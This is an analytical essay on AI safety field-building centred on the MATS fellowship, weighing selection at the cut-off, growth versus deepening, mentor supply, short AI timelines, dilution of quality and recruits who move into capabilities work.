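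That answer is incomplete, because a small difference to an exceptional person can matter a lot. If someone produces ten times as much as an ordinary researcher, raising their chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points is worth half an ordinary researcher, slightly more than raising an ordinary applicant's chance by 40 points. It also matters whether selectors can identify exceptional people in advance. The ML4Good selector could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who ended up in the top tenth, but the two strongest juniors in Chan's post had not made a strong impression at first. If exceptional people are as hard to spot as those two juniors were, some of them are close to the cut-off, but a study would need a very large sample to detect their effect.

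A commenter on the audit proposed going further and admitting one cohort by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd replied that MATS cannot make its mentors take fellows they do not want, that weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when the field may have only a few years. These are good reasons against a full lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past cohorts, which requires no mentor to accept anyone and can measure outcomes without a further wait. The programme would have to register its measures in advance, and someone who did not know which applicants had been admitted would have to classify the outcomes, so that the programme could not publish only flattering results.

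This study could measure what MATS does for people near the cut-off, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether the programme should take 130 fellows instead of 120. Whether to run MATS at all depends on its effect on the whole cohort, including the top fellows and the founders, who have no obvious comparison group. Kidd suggested a database of everyone working in AI safety and how they got there, which would at least show how many of the strongest researchers entered without a fellowship.

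## Growing the field or deepening it

A fellowship with spare money can take more fellows or do more for the ones it has. Suppose its 100 mentors each give six hours a week. They could supervise 300 fellows for two hours each, about what the median MATS fellow got in Winter 2023–24, or 100 fellows for six hours each. People who want to grow the field would mostly choose 300 fellows, and would also start more programmes and organisations. People who want to deepen it would choose 100 and use the extra time for support and for strategic understanding (how AI could cause a catastrophe and which research might prevent it). One MATS mentor, who remembered a 2017 internship spent mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety for three months, recently picked fellows who would be happy to do the same.

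Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, describing MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which had worked better, but considered MATS at least competitive. The comparison is imperfect because Redwood also supervises MATS fellows and has hired some of them.

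### The case for growth

Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training, so she is defending her own line of work. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She starts by arguing that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. This requires that such friends exist and are willing to switch. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that most able people still work on other things, so the field can grow without becoming weaker.

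Bergal's evidence that people will switch includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team funded. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only six people named MATS, which was still new. Bergal warns that some respondents came through these same organisations, and that the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. The survey is much stronger evidence for recruitment in general than for research fellowships.

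Recruitment has coincided with fast growth. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full-time on risks from AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025. If "a few dozen" means about 40, the field grew by roughly 50% a year. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours attributes some of this growth to the rise of large language models but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment.

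New people also need useful work to do. Kidd lists research directions that he thinks could take on many more of them, including AI control (preventing harm from AI systems that may be untrustworthy), governance, and interpretability (studying how models work internally). But a direction with room for more people may not be the best use of their time. In a discussion of ambitious research on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Shlegeris judged that one popular kind of interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what the people working on it could have done instead. A participant in one MATS cohort recalled that between a third and a half of its projects were in that area, though MATS later moved away from it. If Shlegeris is right, many of the people who joined the field in those years would have been more useful working on something else.

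Kidd's other reason for growing the field is that the leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. At that pace they would be 8 to 27 times larger after three years, while safety research growing at 25% a year would only double. A small field may still be enough if every company can copy one good safety method, but if each new model needs its own tests, the work grows with the industry. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, rejects the idea that safety researchers are in a race with companies. He argued in November 2025 that all the safety staff at the big companies had made little difference, because Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as well aligned as anything Anthropic was building. He offered no measurements for this, and Kidd disagreed.

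### How fast mentors would have to multiply

Growth could also ease the mentor shortage, because junior researchers later become mentors. Kidd's favourite example is Neel Nanda, who had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. Kidd now ranks him among the field's most influential mentors.

McAleese's counts of technical researchers imply growth close to the 25% a year that Kidd reports. The table compares that rate with Kidd's goal of growing the field 10 to 100 times in eight years. It assumes that each mentor trains three fellows a year, that those who become mentors do so three years later, and that nobody leaves. The last column gives the share of fellows who must become mentors for mentoring to keep pace with the field.

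| Annual growth | Size after eight years | People with under two years in the field | Fellows who must become mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 times | 36% | 13% |
| 33% | 10 times | 44% | 20% |
| 78% | 100 times | 68% | 82% |

Tenfold growth looks demanding but possible, since the field has grown faster than that before, though from a tiny base. Hundredfold growth would turn 3,000 people into 300,000, and four in five fellows would have to become mentors. Growth on that scale could only happen if most mentors came from outside or each mentor supervised far more people.

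The number of mentors grows much faster when fellows become mentors sooner. If one fellow in ten becomes a mentor, the number of mentors grows by 30% a year when that takes one year, 21% when it takes three and 16% when it takes five. Extra applicants don't add to this growth if the existing mentors have no room for more fellows. A larger pool lets programmes choose better people, but the number who become senior rises only if someone also creates places for them.

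### What short forecasts change

Training mentors takes years that the field may not have. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

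A MATS fellow who starts in January 2027 and stays for an extension will finish between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. On this forecast, companies may have little use for another human researcher by then, let alone one who needs several more years to become a good mentor.

The forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Three months earlier, in August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of this below 4%. That error is a reason for some caution about the model in November, although the model
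 had underestimated the speed-up rather than overestimated it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, while many others remained sceptical.

In the earlier example, a junior reduces the field's research by half a unit in the first year and later adds an expected two units over five years of senior work. As a rough test, the expected gain equals the loss if there is a 25% chance that human research will still matter when the two units arrive, well into the 2030s. Anyone who accepts the November forecast would probably put the chance lower. A successful slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues urge, would raise it. The case for training future mentors therefore depends partly on the short forecasts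 being wrong or on the world acting on them.

In the comments on Bergal's post, someone who expected AI to surpass top experts in 2028 guessed that half of the people entering AI safety over the next year would always be worse than AI at research. This commenter would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment. Someone replied that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year. Others thought the worry applied much less to policy and communications, where the field also needs people.

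Short AI timelines can also be a reason to grow the field. A small group with decades to do the research can work carefully and build each result on the last, but if there are only two years, many people should try different approaches at once. Kidd (2023) wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that MATS had been trying to do this since summer 2022, and that shorter timelines made it more important.

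Having little time is a good reason to add mid-career recruits who can contribute within months, such as experienced engineers or scientists from neighbouring fields. It is a weak reason to add students who need two years of supervision, and AI agents now offer another way to try many approaches at once. In 2023 only about a tenth of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more.

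### The worries MATS answered in 2023

An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement around AI safety, saying this would lower the field's quality. Kidd's 2023 reply addressed three criticisms of programmes like MATS: that they produce more researchers than there are jobs, help AI companies build more powerful systems, and fill the field with people who defer to their mentors.

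Kidd pointed to three teams or organisations that alumni had started, including Apollo Research, as sources of jobs, and expected more employers to follow. He also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more relevant work or gained skills they could use later. Apollo became a substantial employer, but all programmes together have since grown to more than 2,000 fellows a year, and a handful of new organisations cannot employ most of them.

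MATS tried to prevent deference by making fellows responsible for their own projects. One month into the main phase, each had to write a plan that named a danger from AI, explained how the project would help reduce it, and set deadlines. MATS also mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, so they met people who disagreed with their mentor. These measures seem sensible, though Kidd gave no evidence of their effect. At least one safeguard has since lapsed. In 2023 MATS required fellows to know the material of an introductory AI safety course, but someone who took part in the fourth and eighth cohorts remembers having to take such a course only before the fourth.

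### How growth might lower quality

In November 2025, Kidd said that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argued that selective programmes and funders can turn away any weak candidates outreach attracts, and that the field will achieve more overall even if average quality falls.

Adding less productive researchers still raises the field's total output as long as they don't reduce anyone else's. Suppose 1,000 researchers produce one unit each and another 1,000 join who produce half a unit each. Average output falls to 0.75, but total output rises by 50%. The newcomers would have to make the existing researchers half as productive to cancel the gain. Anyone who opposes growth because it lowers average output therefore needs to explain how newcomers could do that much damage.

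Habryka's explanation is that many rejected applicants believe they deserve a place, so they learn what selectors look for and imitate it. Funders and employers then find it harder to trust any application, including honest ones. He fears that, in the worst case, organised groups would try to worsen the field's judgement so that they could get in. He compares this with the pressure on elite universities to lower their standards and inflate grades.

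Kidd replied that in years of selecting for MATS and other organisations, he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards. This answers only part of the objection, because applicants who get in by gaming a test do not complain about it. But Habryka's mechanism remains a hypothesis, with no estimate of how many applicants game tests.

Another commenter worried about how quickly newcomers learn what the field is for. Above a certain growth rate, they mostly learn from one another because they don't have time to absorb the field's knowledge and pass it on. Nobody has said what that rate is. At the current growth rate of 25%, about a third of the people in the field joined less than two years ago. At 78%, two thirds would be that new, and the remaining third probably couldn't teach them much while doing their own research.

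People may also move towards easier problems. One critic accused MATS of replacing mentors who worked on the real difficulties of alignment with people who worked on easy, useless problems. He later said that his comment had been a bit cruel, that MATS was impressively well run, and that he mostly disagreed with the majority view in the field. Kidd said the accusation referred to two mentors in particular, and that the decision about them was tough and informed by feedback from past fellows and by a selection committee that included experts in the mentors' field.

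Fellows have an incentive to choose lower-risk projects, because they need results that employers can recognise and they compete for extensions after about three months. Braun sees the same problem across the field, where jobs and funding favour less ambitious research. Giving fellows more time would help, but ambitious research has its own risks. Shlegeris thought the ambitious mood around interpretability had made the research worse, because people were not careful enough in describing their progress.

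### Recruits who advance AI capabilities

Someone who helped MIRI, an early AI safety organisation, recruit through workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the workshops had their clearest effect on one participant. This participant arrived with little interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later joined OpenAI to make its models more capable. The recruiter still believed the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but warned that brief encounters can redirect people's careers in ways the organisers did not intend.

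Kidd replied to this worry in 2023 that most MATS fellows were already graduate students in subjects such as machine learning, computer science or physics, and would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also paid less than industry internships and advertised mainly through AI safety channels. He estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because safety was neglected. In 2026 a commenter writing on behalf of MATS raised this estimate to about 100 and reported that alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

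MATS produces one person working on capabilities for every eight safety researchers. By the more cautious 2023 estimate, those eight would offset at least 40 people working on capabilities. MATS would do net harm only if one capabilities recruit did more than eight times as much harm as a safety recruit does good. The ratio is much less favourable than in the 2024 alumni survey, where only one respondent (1.4%) worked on capabilities. People may have changed jobs since, or those who worked on capabilities may have been less likely to answer.

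Critics also dispute which jobs count as safety work. Habryka believes that working at the leading companies has pressured many safety researchers to understate the dangers. Anyone who agrees will see some of the eight as part of the problem. Another commenter counted the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as results of early efforts to interest people in AI risk, which would make those efforts strongly harmful so far. One reply was that, by the same reasoning, those efforts also produced the whole movement that now works on these risks. One more recruit also seems unlikely to speed up today's AI industry as much as an early founder did.

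### Whether MATS fellows have got better or worse

Kidd and Habryka disagreed about whether MATS participants were getting better or worse. Kidd said the standard had risen with every cohort for four years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022 and 4.3% in Summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). He also said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had consistently improved, though he had no charts ready to share. Habryka thought it obvious that the typical participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival by the time they finished the programme.

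The acceptance rate is weak evidence for either side. It falls whenever more people apply, regardless of their ability, and Habryka pointed out that his theory that applicants game selection also predicts a falling rate. By Summer 2026 the rate had risen slightly, with about 120 offers for 2,200 applications.

The participant from the fourth and eighth cohorts said that some fellows in the eighth had apparently never thought much about the risk of human extinction, though most were very concerned about it. Fellows who focused most on that risk had been the exception even in the fourth. The participant guessed that quality had fallen slightly because the eighth cohort had fewer very impressive people, but also remembered more very weak fellows in the fourth. If that is right, later selection admitted fewer of both the strongest and the weakest candidates. This could hurt a field that depends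 on a few exceptional researchers, even if the average fellow improved.

Mentors' ratings of fellows could rise even if fellows' strategic understanding fell. Habryka suspected that the ratings had improved because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skills, and asked whether anyone had compared ratings from the same mentors over time. Kidd basically agreed with his explanation. More mentors now cared mainly about carrying out research well, which Kidd considered a good thing. So fellows have probably become better at technical work and may well have become less familiar with the arguments about catastrophic risk, although nobody has measured the second change.

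Whether that is a loss depends on what fellows do after the programme. One defender of the current approach argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that someone can build excellent research tools without believing in extinction risk. A critic answered that MATS can't control what fellows do once they leave, and that those who don't care about the risk will choose jobs for pay and prestige, which often means working on more powerful AI.

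MATS may be able to select for more understanding without giving up much skill. With about 18 applicants for each offer in Summer 2026, it could probably find people who have both. Kidd expects mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over routine experiments.
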